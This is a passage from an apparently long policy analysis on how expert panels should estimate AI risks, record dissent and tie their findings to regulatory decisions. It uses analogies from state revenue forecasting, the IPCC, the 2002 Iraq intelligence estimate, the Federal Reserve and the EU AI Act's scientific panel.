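The 10 percent trigger in the nine-member example already reflects a judgment about how the cost of safeguards compares with the harm they would prevent. If safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a harm worth 10, they are worth having whenever the chance of that harm is above 10 percent. If the harm is 100 times the cost, the trigger should be 1 percent. A member who thinks the chance is 7 percent but says 10 to be on the safe side has counted the severity of the harm twice, once in the trigger and once in the estimate.

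Revenue forecasters do something similar in the other direction. Suppose a state expects $10 billion, with a typical error of $300 million, and each dollar of shortfall does three times as much damage as a dollar of surplus. The state minimizes the expected damage by budgeting for about $9.8 billion, a figure with a 25 percent chance of being too high. If the typical error doubles, the figure falls to about $9.6 billion. This would explain why states underestimate more when revenue is hard to predict.

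The forecaster can publish $9.8 billion, or publish $10 billion and let the legislature keep $200 million in reserve. Spending is the same either way, but only the second method shows everyone how much caution the state is applying. It also prevents people from adding the margin twice. In Louisiana, Barras held out for a lower forecast and, after accepting one, said he hoped legislators would not spend it all.

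A panel can't count on its members' margins to cancel out, either. Boyd and Dadayan describe executive forecasters as fearing shortfalls, which they have to manage, while legislative forecasters may be more upset to discover money they could have spent. The average of their forecasts would depend on how many of each are on the panel. On an AI panel, a biosecurity expert might round up and an engineer who dislikes needless restrictions might round down. If all nine panel members raised their answers by half for safety, the median would go from 8 to 12 percent and trigger the safeguards, even though nobody's view of the model had changed.

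The main argument for cautious estimates is that the people who use them may not be cautious. A legislature that spends every dollar of forecast revenue has no reserve except the margin the forecaster built in. A developer that sets its own trigger for action might set it too high, or find reasons to raise it after seeing the panel's answer. An expert who expects this has an understandable reason to exaggerate the risk. But developers and regulators will eventually notice the exaggeration and start discounting the panel's findings, including the accurate ones. Nobody can score the members fairly, either, if their answers mix belief with caution.

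Aviation regulators set a cautious limit on dangerous failures, so engineers don't need to add caution by inflating their estimates of how often a part will fail. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

Neutral estimates should still allow for weaknesses in the evidence. If testers probably failed to draw out everything a model can do, raising the estimate makes it more accurate rather than adding a safety margin. Murray and colleagues expect this problem to outweigh every other source of uncertainty in risk models like theirs, because it would make all the estimates too low at once. Panel members should state the adjustment openly, for example, "The tests suggest 5 percent, but I think they missed something,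 so my answer is 9 percent."

It is better for the panel to give neutral estimates and for someone to fix the trigger before the panel reports. Members who think the trigger is too high can say so in a separate answer. Fixing the trigger first also makes the aggregation rule less important in many cases. With a trigger of 1 percent, all nine members' estimates in the example would be at or above it, so every rule would lead to safeguards. With a trigger of 20 percent, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds would all be below it. The three averages lead to different decisions only when the trigger falls between 8 and 16.4 percent, and in that case the panel should report that its finding depends on the rule.

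## Recording disagreement and dissent

When a panel's finding depends on the aggregation rule, its members disagree in a way that readers ought to know about. But many expert bodies publish a single agreed text, so readers can't tell whether everyone held much the same view or a few members had a serious worry that the rest did not share.

### What drops out of an agreed text

Suppose a panel publishes only the sentences that every member will sign, and each member, judging independently, is 95 percent likely to accept any given sentence. A panel of nine will keep about 63 percent of its draft, and a panel of forty will keep about 13 percent. The most specific claims are usually the hardest to accept, so a precise warning is more likely to be cut than a vague one.

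Panel members can reach agreement by making a sentence vaguer. Three biologists who put the chance of a serious attack at 5, 20 and 60 percent can't agree on a number, but they can all sign "there is a meaningful risk," from which a regulator learns almost nothing.

Averaging hides the individual estimates. In the nine-member example, a regulator who saw only the median of 8 percent would not know that one member estimated 60 percent. That member may have misread a test, or may be the only one who has worked with the pathogen. A regulator who knows about the higher estimate can at least ask for the reasoning behind it.

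### Sea level in the 2007 climate report

In early 2007, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. RealClimate (2007) reproduced the table, whose heading described a range "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow." The projection assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rates observed from 1993 to 2003, so it left out the possibility that glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica would start sliding into the sea much faster. Slides from the University of Reading show that the panel did add a caveat that larger values "cannot be excluded."

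The full report gave a scientific reason for the omission, which was that the best models did not include all the processes thinning the edges of the ice sheets (IPCC, 2007). Scientists also disagreed about what the thinning meant. Jonathan Gregory, one of the report's authors, told Scienceline (2007) that some of them suspected it was temporary and not necessarily due to global warming. He added that ice sheets take centuries to melt. In the same article, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer called the ice sheets "a big threat."

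The range looked complete even though it left out the disputed part. Some newspapers reported that the IPCC had cut its highest projection from 88 centimeters to 59, a claim RealClimate had to correct. An article carried by Grist warned that projections from such models "may seriously understate" the rise in sea level. The Dutch government's Delta Committee, which was planning flood defenses, had the money and expertise to get a second opinion. It consulted its own scientists and in 2008 recommended preparing for a rise of 65 to 130 centimeters by 2100. When the IPCC included an estimate for rapid ice flow in its 2013 report, the top of its likely range for 2100 rose to 98 centimeters.

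The panel stated the uncertainty in the table's heading, but it gave a number only for the part its members could agree on and described the rest in words, and people repeated the number. The panel could have asked its ice specialists for their own ranges and printed those beside the model's.

Those who warned of faster sea level rise also got some things wrong. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) argued that scientists' caution was keeping them from communicating a serious threat, and called for a panel of leading scientists to hear the evidence and promptly issue a plainly written report. To show how fast the sea could rise, Hansen imagined the ice sheets adding 1 centimeter between 2005 and 2015, with the amount doubling each decade after that, for a total of about 5 meters by 2100. This was an illustration, not a forecast, but satellite measurements for 2016 to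 2020 showed the ice sheets adding about 1 centimeter a decade, half of what the doubling would require.

### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

Any American intelligence agency that disagrees with a joint assessment can write its objection into the document. On October 1, 2002, the agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons programs. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They based this partly on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which they thought were for enriching uranium.

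The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed. It wrote that the activities the agencies had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons program, and it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb. It accepted the view of technical experts at the Department of Energy that the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium, and thought they were more likely meant for artillery rockets.

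The classified estimate included this dissent, and its summary referred readers to it. Three days later, the CIA released an unclassified paper that left out the bureau's objection to the main nuclear judgment. The paper reduced the argument about the tubes to a remark that "some" specialists believed they were for conventional weapons. Congress authorized the use of force the following week. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the classified estimate's five-page summary.

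The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. In 2004, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons of mass destruction, reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and that there was no sign of a concerted effort to restart it.

A better-placed dissent probably would not have prevented the war, which the administration had other reasons to want. But many legislators and nearly all of the public saw a version that made the agencies look more united than they were. Recording a dissent does little good if the next person to summarize the document can leave it out. A panel on AI risk could require every summary of its finding, including the developer's press release, to print the dissent next to the finding in the dissenters' own words.

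### How often the dissenter is right

The same State Department bureau accepted the other agencies' judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but the Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of either. Other dissenters have been wrong. In September 1961, a US intelligence estimate said the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Air Force intelligence objected because it thought there were more, but there were fewer than ten.

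How seriously to take a lone dissenter depends largely on where everyone else got their evidence. Suppose nine members each have separate evidence that is right two times in three, and yes and no were equally likely at the start. Eight say a model is below the threshold and one says it is above. Seven of the eight verdicts are left over after one cancels the dissent, and each of them doubles the odds in the majority's favor, so the chance that the dissenter is right is

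1 ÷ (1 + 2⁷) = 1/129, or less than 1 percent.

The size of a majority doesn't by itself show how likely it is to be right, because its members may all rely on the same evidence. Suppose a panel splits eight to one. The eight all relied on one test from the developer, while the dissenter ran a separate test that was just as reliable. The panel then has one piece of evidence on each side, so the dissenter is as likely to be right as the majority.

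Readers can't tell from a published vote of eight to one whether the dissenter used different evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently. They can tell only if the panel also publishes the dissenter's reasons and says which evidence each side used.

### How AI bodies mark disagreement

Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair of the International AI Safety Report, Yoshua Bengio, tries to bring the advisers nominated by governments to a consensus. If they can't reach one, he makes the final decision, including on wording. Advisers who still disagree with the near-final draft can have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix. These procedures cover only the first two versions of the report.

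The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) names one adviser, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, in its section on differing views. Seoighe thought the tone was too negative and could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. Seoighe also wanted later versions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, and to discuss human rights assessments. The objection took up a few lines and did the report no obvious harm. But it was about tone and coverage. The contributors also wrote in their conclusion that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major," around capabilities and risks, and readers can't tell who took which side on those questions.

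By the 2026 edition, the advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the table of contents lists no section for differing views. Bengio and colleagues describe disagreements among researchers in the text. For example, they write that some economists expect AI to have little effect on total employment while others expect large falls in wages and employment, partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. This is more useful than a vote count because readers learn what to watch for, but it does not show whether any contributors thought the report's own conclusions were too strong or too weak.

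A chair who has the final decision can publish a clear sentence that a committee would have made vague, but readers then have to trust the chair's judgment of which disagreements deserve space.

The UN's scientific panel has an explicit mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. Its first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), states that the content represents "a broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. The panel has forty members, and a reader can't tell whether thirty-nine or twenty-five of them supported a particular point. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel had smoothed over its members' disagreements, and asked it to publish its threshold for consensus and its method for handling minority positions.

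Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed allowing notes of dissenting opinions. It also recommended letting an advisory council amend the report by a two-thirds vote, to encourage political support, and approve the final text by the same majority if consensus failed. The two ideas fit together awkwardly, because scientists would need a way to record dissent from the council's amendments as well as from their colleagues.

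A network of ten government members working on AI testing, including the EU and the United States, uses a simpler format. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the points the network's members agree on separately from the unsettled questions. They agree that evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they run it. They have not settled how much testers should reveal about their methods when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. This format takes almost no extra work and prevents readers from mistaking vague wording for agreement, but the list of unsettled questions does not give each side's arguments.

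### Why research priorities are easier to agree on

On May 18 and 19, 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and ByteDance, as well as academics and government officials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes how the organizers sent a draft to all participants and revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The result was meant to bring together "points of broad consensus."

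The participants agreed on a lot. They added a fourth area of research, on helping society withstand AI failures and misuse, to the original three of assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. They also called for better tests of models that can detect when they are being evaluated, and for studies of how much models help would-be attackers.

Agreement was easier because the document covers technical research and leaves out policy. It also gives examples of work that competitors can share without giving up much, as rival aircraft makers do with safety information. A research agenda can also add topics until everyone finds their own in it. Someone who doubts that models will help terrorists can still support a study to find out. A panel that has to say whether a model crosses a threshold can't satisfy both sides by adding a topic.

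The text becomes less informative where it comes closer to a forecast. It warns that a major biological attack made possible by AI "may be possible within months or years." A contributor who reads this as a warning about next spring and one who reads it as a remark about the 2030s could both sign it. Readers outside the process can't tell whether the phrase expresses a shared view or hides a wide disagreement.

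### What 272 experts agreed on

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the spread of opinion on AI risk among 272 experts from 37 countries. The survey ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could revise their own answers.

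The study covered 24 risks, but experts rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Experts who were unsure could spread their points across several levels instead of picking one. Each expert rated severity twice, once assuming that organizations and governments would take no further steps against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

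| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no further steps | Average chance with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without further steps, 18 of the 24 risks had an average chance of catastrophe of at least 10 percent. With practical efforts, each of the 24 still had an average chance of at least 5 percent.

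Experts also rated, on a five-point scale, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. For these questions, the study used a strict definition of consensus, requiring at least 90 percent of the answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to be exactly on it. By this standard, experts agreed on 81 percent of the cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable" but only 14 percent of those where it was "moderately vulnerable." The scale may explain part of this gap, because nobody can answer higher than "extremely." Experts mostly saw AI's users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and the developers of general-purpose AI, governments and standards bodies as the most responsible.

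Even a strict definition of consensus can hide strong disagreement from a minority. Suppose 100 experts rate a developer's responsibility, and 61 answer 4, 15 answer 3, 15 answer 5 and nine answer 1. This counts as consensus, although those nine think the developer has no responsibility.

For severity, the researchers published distributions instead of applying the rule. These are a large improvement on a single number, but each curve is an average across experts. The average chance of catastrophe would be 20 percent if every expert gave that answer, or if one in five were certain of catastrophe and the others ruled it out. The study's 95 percent confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9 to 26.4 percent, doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it describes uncertainty about the average. The researchers do report that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophe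 was, and they published the data so that others can examine the individual answers.

The broad definition of catastrophe also makes the numbers hard to use. It includes events that cause more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. Two experts who both said 20 percent may have had very different events in mind. The experts were specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other experts do, and 79 percent came from Europe or North America. They also had no demonstrated record of accurate forecasting.

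Some of this detail disappeared when the results reached a wider audience. A headline on the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. Only the sentence below it attributes this estimate to experts. Anyone who copies the headline alone will present an average of differing opinions as a fact.

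### The case for keeping disagreement private

Regulators can still use advice from a divided panel. After the FDA's committees began voting simultaneously, only about a quarter of their votes were unanimous, and the agency went on using their advice. Recorded dissent does have a drawback. A regulator who restricts a model after a six-to-three vote can expect the developer's lawyers to quote the three dissenters, and the lawyers would have less to work with if the panel had published only its conclusion. But a panel that appears united risks losing more authority later if its disagreements leak.

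People will quote dissents selectively, as they do agreed texts, and as the newspapers did with the sea-level range. A panel can make this harder by asking dissenters to state what they accept as well as what they reject. Three members who think a model falls below a weapons threshold may still think it needs stronger safeguards, and a dissent that says both would be much less useful for a developer to quote.

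The most serious objection is that publicity changes what members are willing to say. A scientist who hopes to work for a developer may not want their name on a dissent against it. Research on the US Federal Reserve gives some idea of how large this problem is. Members of its interest-rate committee thought they were speaking privately until 1993, when they learned that transcripts of their past meetings still existed. The Fed soon decided to publish the transcripts after a five-year delay, so from then on members knew that their words would become public.

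In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals in meetings after the Federal Reserve agreed in 1993 to publish the transcripts. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to analyze what members talked about, comparing newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, with experienced ones. After the change, the newer members covered more topics and cited more figures when discussing the economy, which suggests that they prepared better, but they conformed more when discussing interest rate decisions. They also had more influence on what others later discussed, so Hansen, McMahon and Prat concluded that better preparation probably outweighed the conformity.

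Other things were changing at the Fed in those years, and influence over a conversation only indirectly measures its quality. An interest-rate committee also meets again within weeks, so a member can raise a point next time, while an AI panel may judge a model only once. Still, the pattern suggests publishing members' final positions and reasons but keeping the discussion confidential. The Bank of England does roughly this. It publishes each member's vote, and after a 2014 review it agreed to publish transcripts of its decision meetings eight years later while keeping the earlier deliberations private.

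The European Central Bank publishes accounts of its meetings without attributing views to named members. One reason is that many members are governors of national central banks, and their governments might press them to vote in the national interest. An international AI panel could have the same problem, especially for members who live in a country with a large AI industry.

### Four ways to record dissent

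| Method | What readers learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| All members' estimates, without names | How far apart the members are | No reasons, and members may exaggerate to make their view stand out |
| Signed minority report | Who disagrees and why | Exposes dissenters to pressure, so some will stay silent |
| Anonymous reasons | Why members disagree | Nobody can weigh the author's expertise or conflicts of interest |
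| Minority right to demand a test | What the disputed test shows | Time, money and needless tests |

Publishing every estimate is the easiest method, and a panel of nine can do it in one line. It works best when members record their estimates secretly. Readers can see that someone said 60 percent, but not whether that person knows something important.

A signed report solves this problem and lets outsiders question its authors. It takes days to write well, and on a panel about biological weapons it may contain details too dangerous to publish. The panel would then need a full version for the regulator and a shorter one for the public. A neutral person should check that the public version keeps the dissenters' main argument, so that the majority can't weaken that argument by calling it sensitive.

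Anonymity gives panel members only limited protection. If a panel has one virologist, readers will know who wrote the paragraph about growing viruses. Anonymity also weakens the incentive to be careful, because there is no public record of who was wrong. A panel could keep the names sealed for a few years and then release them, as the Federal Reserve does with its meeting transcripts. Members would have some protection from immediate pressure but would still expect people to judge their reasoning later.

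None of these three methods resolves the disagreement. A minority trigger, a rule that lets a small number of members require further testing, might do so. The designer's main choice is how many members should be needed to require the testing.

Suppose a panel has nine members who judge independently. When a model is safe, each member has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly wanting another test. When the model has a dangerous capability that is hard to see, each has a 40 percent chance of noticing signs of it. These assumptions give the following results:

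| Members needed to demand a test | Safe models that get a needless test | Dangerous models that get a further test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 99% |
| 2 | 23% | 93% |
| 3 | 5% | 77% |
| 5 (a majority) | 0.1% | 27% |

A majority rule almost never leads to an unnecessary test, but it misses nearly three-quarters of the dangerous models. Letting any single member demand a test catches almost all of them but sends most safe models back for more work. Requiring two members looks like a good compromise if a test costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, and requiring three makes sense if tests are expensive. Letting a minority demand a test would work less well if members tend to make the same errors.

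The power to demand tests needs limits, or a member who wants to delay a release could keep asking for more, much as one legislator in Louisiana held up a revenue forecast for five months. Members who demand a test should name it, say what result would change their minds and accept a deadline. Recording that criterion before the test also protects the dissenters, because the majority can't later dismiss an alarming result as unimportant.

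Some tests will take too long to be useful for the model under review. The trial with 153 novices gave them eight weeks in the laboratory, and Anthropic released a new version of Mythos about two months after the previous one. When a model may soon be replaced, members could ask for a shorter test, such as having a second team spend a week trying to draw out the disputed capability. If only a long trial will settle the question, the panel should publish its finding on time, mark it as contested and name the trial needed.

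## Connecting the finding to a decision

Even a timely finding that includes every dissent can change nothing if the people who decide about the model are free to ignore it. At least 26 US states address this problem by making a forecast binding, so the governor or legislature must use it when writing the budget. Governments and developers have mostly not decided what should follow from an expert finding about AI.

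### Indiana's case for an accepted forecast

Mikesell and Ross (2014), in *State Revenue Forecasts and Political Acceptance*, argue that a forecast's accuracy is irrelevant if the people writing the budget don't treat the forecast as a limit on spending. Suppose one method misses by 4 percent, but legislators use it only half the time and otherwise pick a number that misses by 8 percent. The budget figure then misses by 6 percent on average, so a method that misses by 5 percent would serve the state better if both parties always used it.

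Mikesell (2018), in *Often Wrong, Never Uncertain*, traces Indiana's consensus forecasting system to the mid-1970s, when the budget process broke down under divided government, although the forecasts of the time had not been especially inaccurate. Indiana's forecasts since then have been about as accurate as other states', or slightly better, but Mikesell credits the system with making the forecast binding in practice. Acceptable accuracy helped, though the forecasts did not have to be perfect.

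Mikesell and Ross also found that Indiana's own process produced smaller errors than naive forecasts would have over the same decades. They add that politicians could easily have ignored the naive forecasts because of how they would have erred during recessions. A governor also has more trouble disowning a number agreed to through an appointee than one produced by a formula.

Mikesell helped prepare Indiana's forecasts for 40 years, so this account is partly an insider's defense of the system. One state's history also can't show whether politicians respected the forecast because it was a consensus or would have respected any competent forecast. Mikesell does not recommend that other governments copy Indiana's process.

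The argument is weaker for AI because a developer and a regulator may never learn that a convenient finding about a model was wrong. In Indiana, if both parties accept a forecast because it is convenient, the state soon runs short of money. It is safer to seek the developer's and regulator's agreement on the panel's members, questions and procedure before the model exists, when neither knows which finding will suit them.

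### What a binding forecast does and does not bind

In Boyd and Dadayan's 2013 survey, 26 of the 34 states that gave usable answers said that the revenue estimate binds the budget. The total across all states may have been higher. Most of the 26 had the rule in their constitution or a statute, and a handful relied on custom. In Connecticut, the governor's proposal must use the January estimate, and the budget the legislature adopts must use the newer April estimate.

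North Carolina's forecast is informal, and an official there told the survey that neither branch has to use it, but it still matters. OSBM's *Consensus Revenue Forecast* (2026), from the governor's budget office, reports that economists from the two branches raised their forecast for the coming fiscal year by $713 million, or 2.1 percent, between March and May. State law cuts the income tax further if revenue passes set amounts, and the economists expected the rate to fall from 3.99 percent in 2026 to 2.99 percent in 2028.

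Under this arrangement, the consequence depends on revenue, and the forecasters predict whether it will happen. An AI regulator could do the same for any measurable outcome. For instance, extra safeguards could apply automatically if a model raises novices' laboratory success rate by 10 percentage points in a trial. The regulator would then need the panel's judgment only for questions that no trial can answer in time.

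Washington State shows that an official forecast does not necessarily keep spending within expected revenue. In *State budgets regularly appropriate more than the revenue forecast*, an analysis for the Washington Research Council, Makings (2026) found that legislators had appropriated more than they expected to collect in nearly every budget since at least 2005–07. In the 2023–25 budget period, spending exceeded revenue by $4.842 billion, but not because revenue fell short of the forecast. The legislature covered the difference with reserves and transfers from other accounts.

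Except during the Great Recession, this had usually worked because forecasts tended to rise during the two-year budget period and narrow the gap. Legislators may have learned to count on the increase, but in 2023–25 the gap widened. Delaware does the opposite and budgets less than its forecast revenue.

A forecast can bind everyone to the same estimate of revenue without limiting what they spend. Similarly, a developer could accept that its model has crossed a threshold and then add only token safeguards. The required response therefore needs to be as specific as the finding. An outsider can test whether a company follows a rule such as "no detailed virology help for users whose identity and employer the company has not checked," but almost any change would satisfy a requirement for "stronger protections."

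### The cost of a late finding

Boyd and Dadayan measured how much accuracy states lose by forecasting revenue early. After they adjusted for how hard revenue was to predict, each additional week between preparing a forecast and the start of the fiscal year was associated with about 0.05 percentage points more error. Ten weeks therefore corresponds to about half a percentage point more error, or $50 million for a state that collects $10 billion.

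Among states with annual budgets, the fastest quarter finished their forecasts at most about 7.5 weeks ahead, and the slowest quarter at least 20.5 weeks ahead. That 13-week difference was associated with 0.6 to 0.7 points more forecast error. Boyd and Dadayan had only one delay figure per state, so they compared slow states with fast ones, which may differ in other ways. But errors were also larger in the second year of two-year budgets, which supports the conclusion that forecasting further ahead increases error.

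More frequent updates showed no such benefit. The 22 states that forecast once a year had a median error of 2.3 percent on the sales tax, compared with 2.7 percent for the six states that forecast four times a year. On the personal income tax, the figures were 4.3 and 4.0 percent. There was also no relationship between frequency and accuracy in statistical models that accounted for the difficulty of the forecast.

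There are several possible reasons. Forecasters who revise often may react to random changes in collections. States with volatile revenue may also update more often because they need to. The study scored the forecast each state used when it adopted its budget, so later updates could not have improved the score. Boyd and Dadayan still recommend regular updates because officials can adjust spending during the year.

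These results suggest that an AI panel should issue one finding shortly before the decision rather than a series of small revisions. The panel would also have to work quickly, because with two months between Mythos releases, a panel that needed ten weeks would report on a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

The US government's framework for reviewing models before release is tighter still. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the government disclaims any power to approve or block a release in advance, and that Europe has no check before release. Even so, after the government's June order against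 Anthropic's models, Lawfare's analysis described the American system as licensing in practice.

If a panel gets the full 30 days but the official who receives its finding needs two weeks of that to decide, the panel has 16 days to work. That is enough for short tests and two rounds of sealed estimates with a discussion in between, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial. The organizer would have to run such trials on earlier models and ask the panel how much the new one is likely to differ.

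The words "up to" also allow a developer to give access for only a few days. The time allowed should start on the day the panel can use the model, and a developer that provides access late should have to delay the release.

A finding also needs an end date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or its surrounding software and users change their behavior. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one fails. They would review slow-moving matters such as company governance periodically, add reviews after a new release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for the fastest changes.

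A finding about biological weapons, for example, could list the model's version, safeguards and available tools. If the developer then connected the model to automated laboratory equipment, the finding would lapse even though the model was the same. The rules should specify which safeguards apply until the panel reports again, because a developer could otherwise gain by letting a strict finding expire.

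### From an EU panel's alert to an investigation

The EU has gone furthest in writing down how a regulator must handle experts' warnings about AI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. Each EU country, plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, should have one to three members if it has suitable applicants, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. During their term, members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

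The panel itself can't demand documents from a developer. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them, but only with the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members on a panel of 60. The rapporteur must also show that the task can't be done without the documents. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, and it must give reasons if it refuses.

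The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. The European Commission's *Article 90*, a page on that part of the AI Act, gives two grounds for one. The panel must suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the law's conditions for a model with systemic risk. An alert then goes through these steps:

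1. More than half of all the members vote for it, which means 31 of 60. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to process the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only once the panel has supplied it.
3. The AI Office decides whether to act. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview of the panel's powers, an alert allows the Commission to request documents, evaluate the model and ask the developer for changes. It can also lead the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties.
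4. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The deadline is valuable because it prevents officials from leaving a warning unanswered indefinitely. But the regulation's article on alerts does not require the AI Office to explain why it closed one, although the rules on document requests require reasons for a refusal. According to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, part of the law's introductory text, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations," but the operative rules allow the AI Office to do nothing.

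The voting rule is demanding because it counts all 60 members, not just those who vote, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. If 45 members take part, 31 of them (69 percent) have to support the alert. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability that is hard to see, and each member independently has a 40 percent chance of noticing signs of it. There is an 88 percent chance that at least 20 members will notice, which is enough to ask for documents. But there is less than a 5 percent chance that the 31 needed for the alert will notice, so those who do would need to persuade others.

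Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may see the documents the developer provides, and they may not show them to the rest of the panel. Most of the members voting on an alert would therefore depend on three colleagues' account of the evidence. Restricting access protects trade secrets and dangerous details, but 31 votes may then reflect only three independent readings. The panel could reduce this problem by choosing a rapporteur and contributors who disagree at the outset.

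Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before it gained full powers to investigate. But according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), it did not appoint the panel until June 1, 2026. That was only two months before it gained those powers.

The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet. Neither the European Commission's page on the panel, updated on November 5, nor its account of the November 23 meeting mentions one, though the AI Office could have received one in confidence.

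The panel has had some influence without issuing an alert, by contributing questions to the Commission's October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open in December or January, and fines could reach 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. OpenAI had disclosed its breach of Hugging Face in July. The delay may partly reflect a legal dispute over whether the law's research exemption covers incidents during testing.

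The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no comparable route to a decision. It timed its brief on the Hugging Face breach for the week when world leaders met in New York, which was a sensible way to get attention. The brief suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but it did not name an official who had to respond by a set date. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, is also a member of the EU panel, so a regulator should not treat agreement between the two bodies as fully independent confirmation.

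### The panel that was to verify AGI

One expert panel on AI was supposed to have direct financial consequences. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

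A positive verdict would have ended the companies' revenue-sharing agreement and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, although the research rights would have expired in 2030 anyway. So OpenAI stood to gain from a positive verdict and Microsoft from a negative one. Rival interests can keep a panel honest, as they do in consensus states, but only if both sides accept the test.

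The history of the definition suggests how hard that would have been. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a report that an earlier agreement treated AGI as the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is measurable, but accountants are better placed than AI experts to assess it. In February 2026, the companies said that their contractual definition and their process for applying it had not changed.

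In April, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the reason to have a panel. Under the amended terms that OpenAI (2026) announced, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. That inference is reasonable, but in its announcement OpenAI did not mention the panel or say what had happened to the provision on research methods.

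Five months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed whether the company's new GPT-6 Astra model was AGI and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Brockman did not specify a definition or test. His statement was a personal opinion rather than a formal declaration by the company, so it might not have gone to the panel even under the old terms.

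If it had, the experts would have faced an awkward choice between two test results. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. With a large sum at stake, each company would have had a strong reason to argue for a different setup.

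Two companies sensibly avoided that argument by replacing the verdict with fixed dates and a cap. A regulator can sometimes do something similar. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has the high-impact capabilities that make it a systemic risk, and counting calculations doesn't require an expert panel. But the count is a crude measure of danger, and it can't show whether a particular model would help someone make a weapon.

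### Who may overrule the panel

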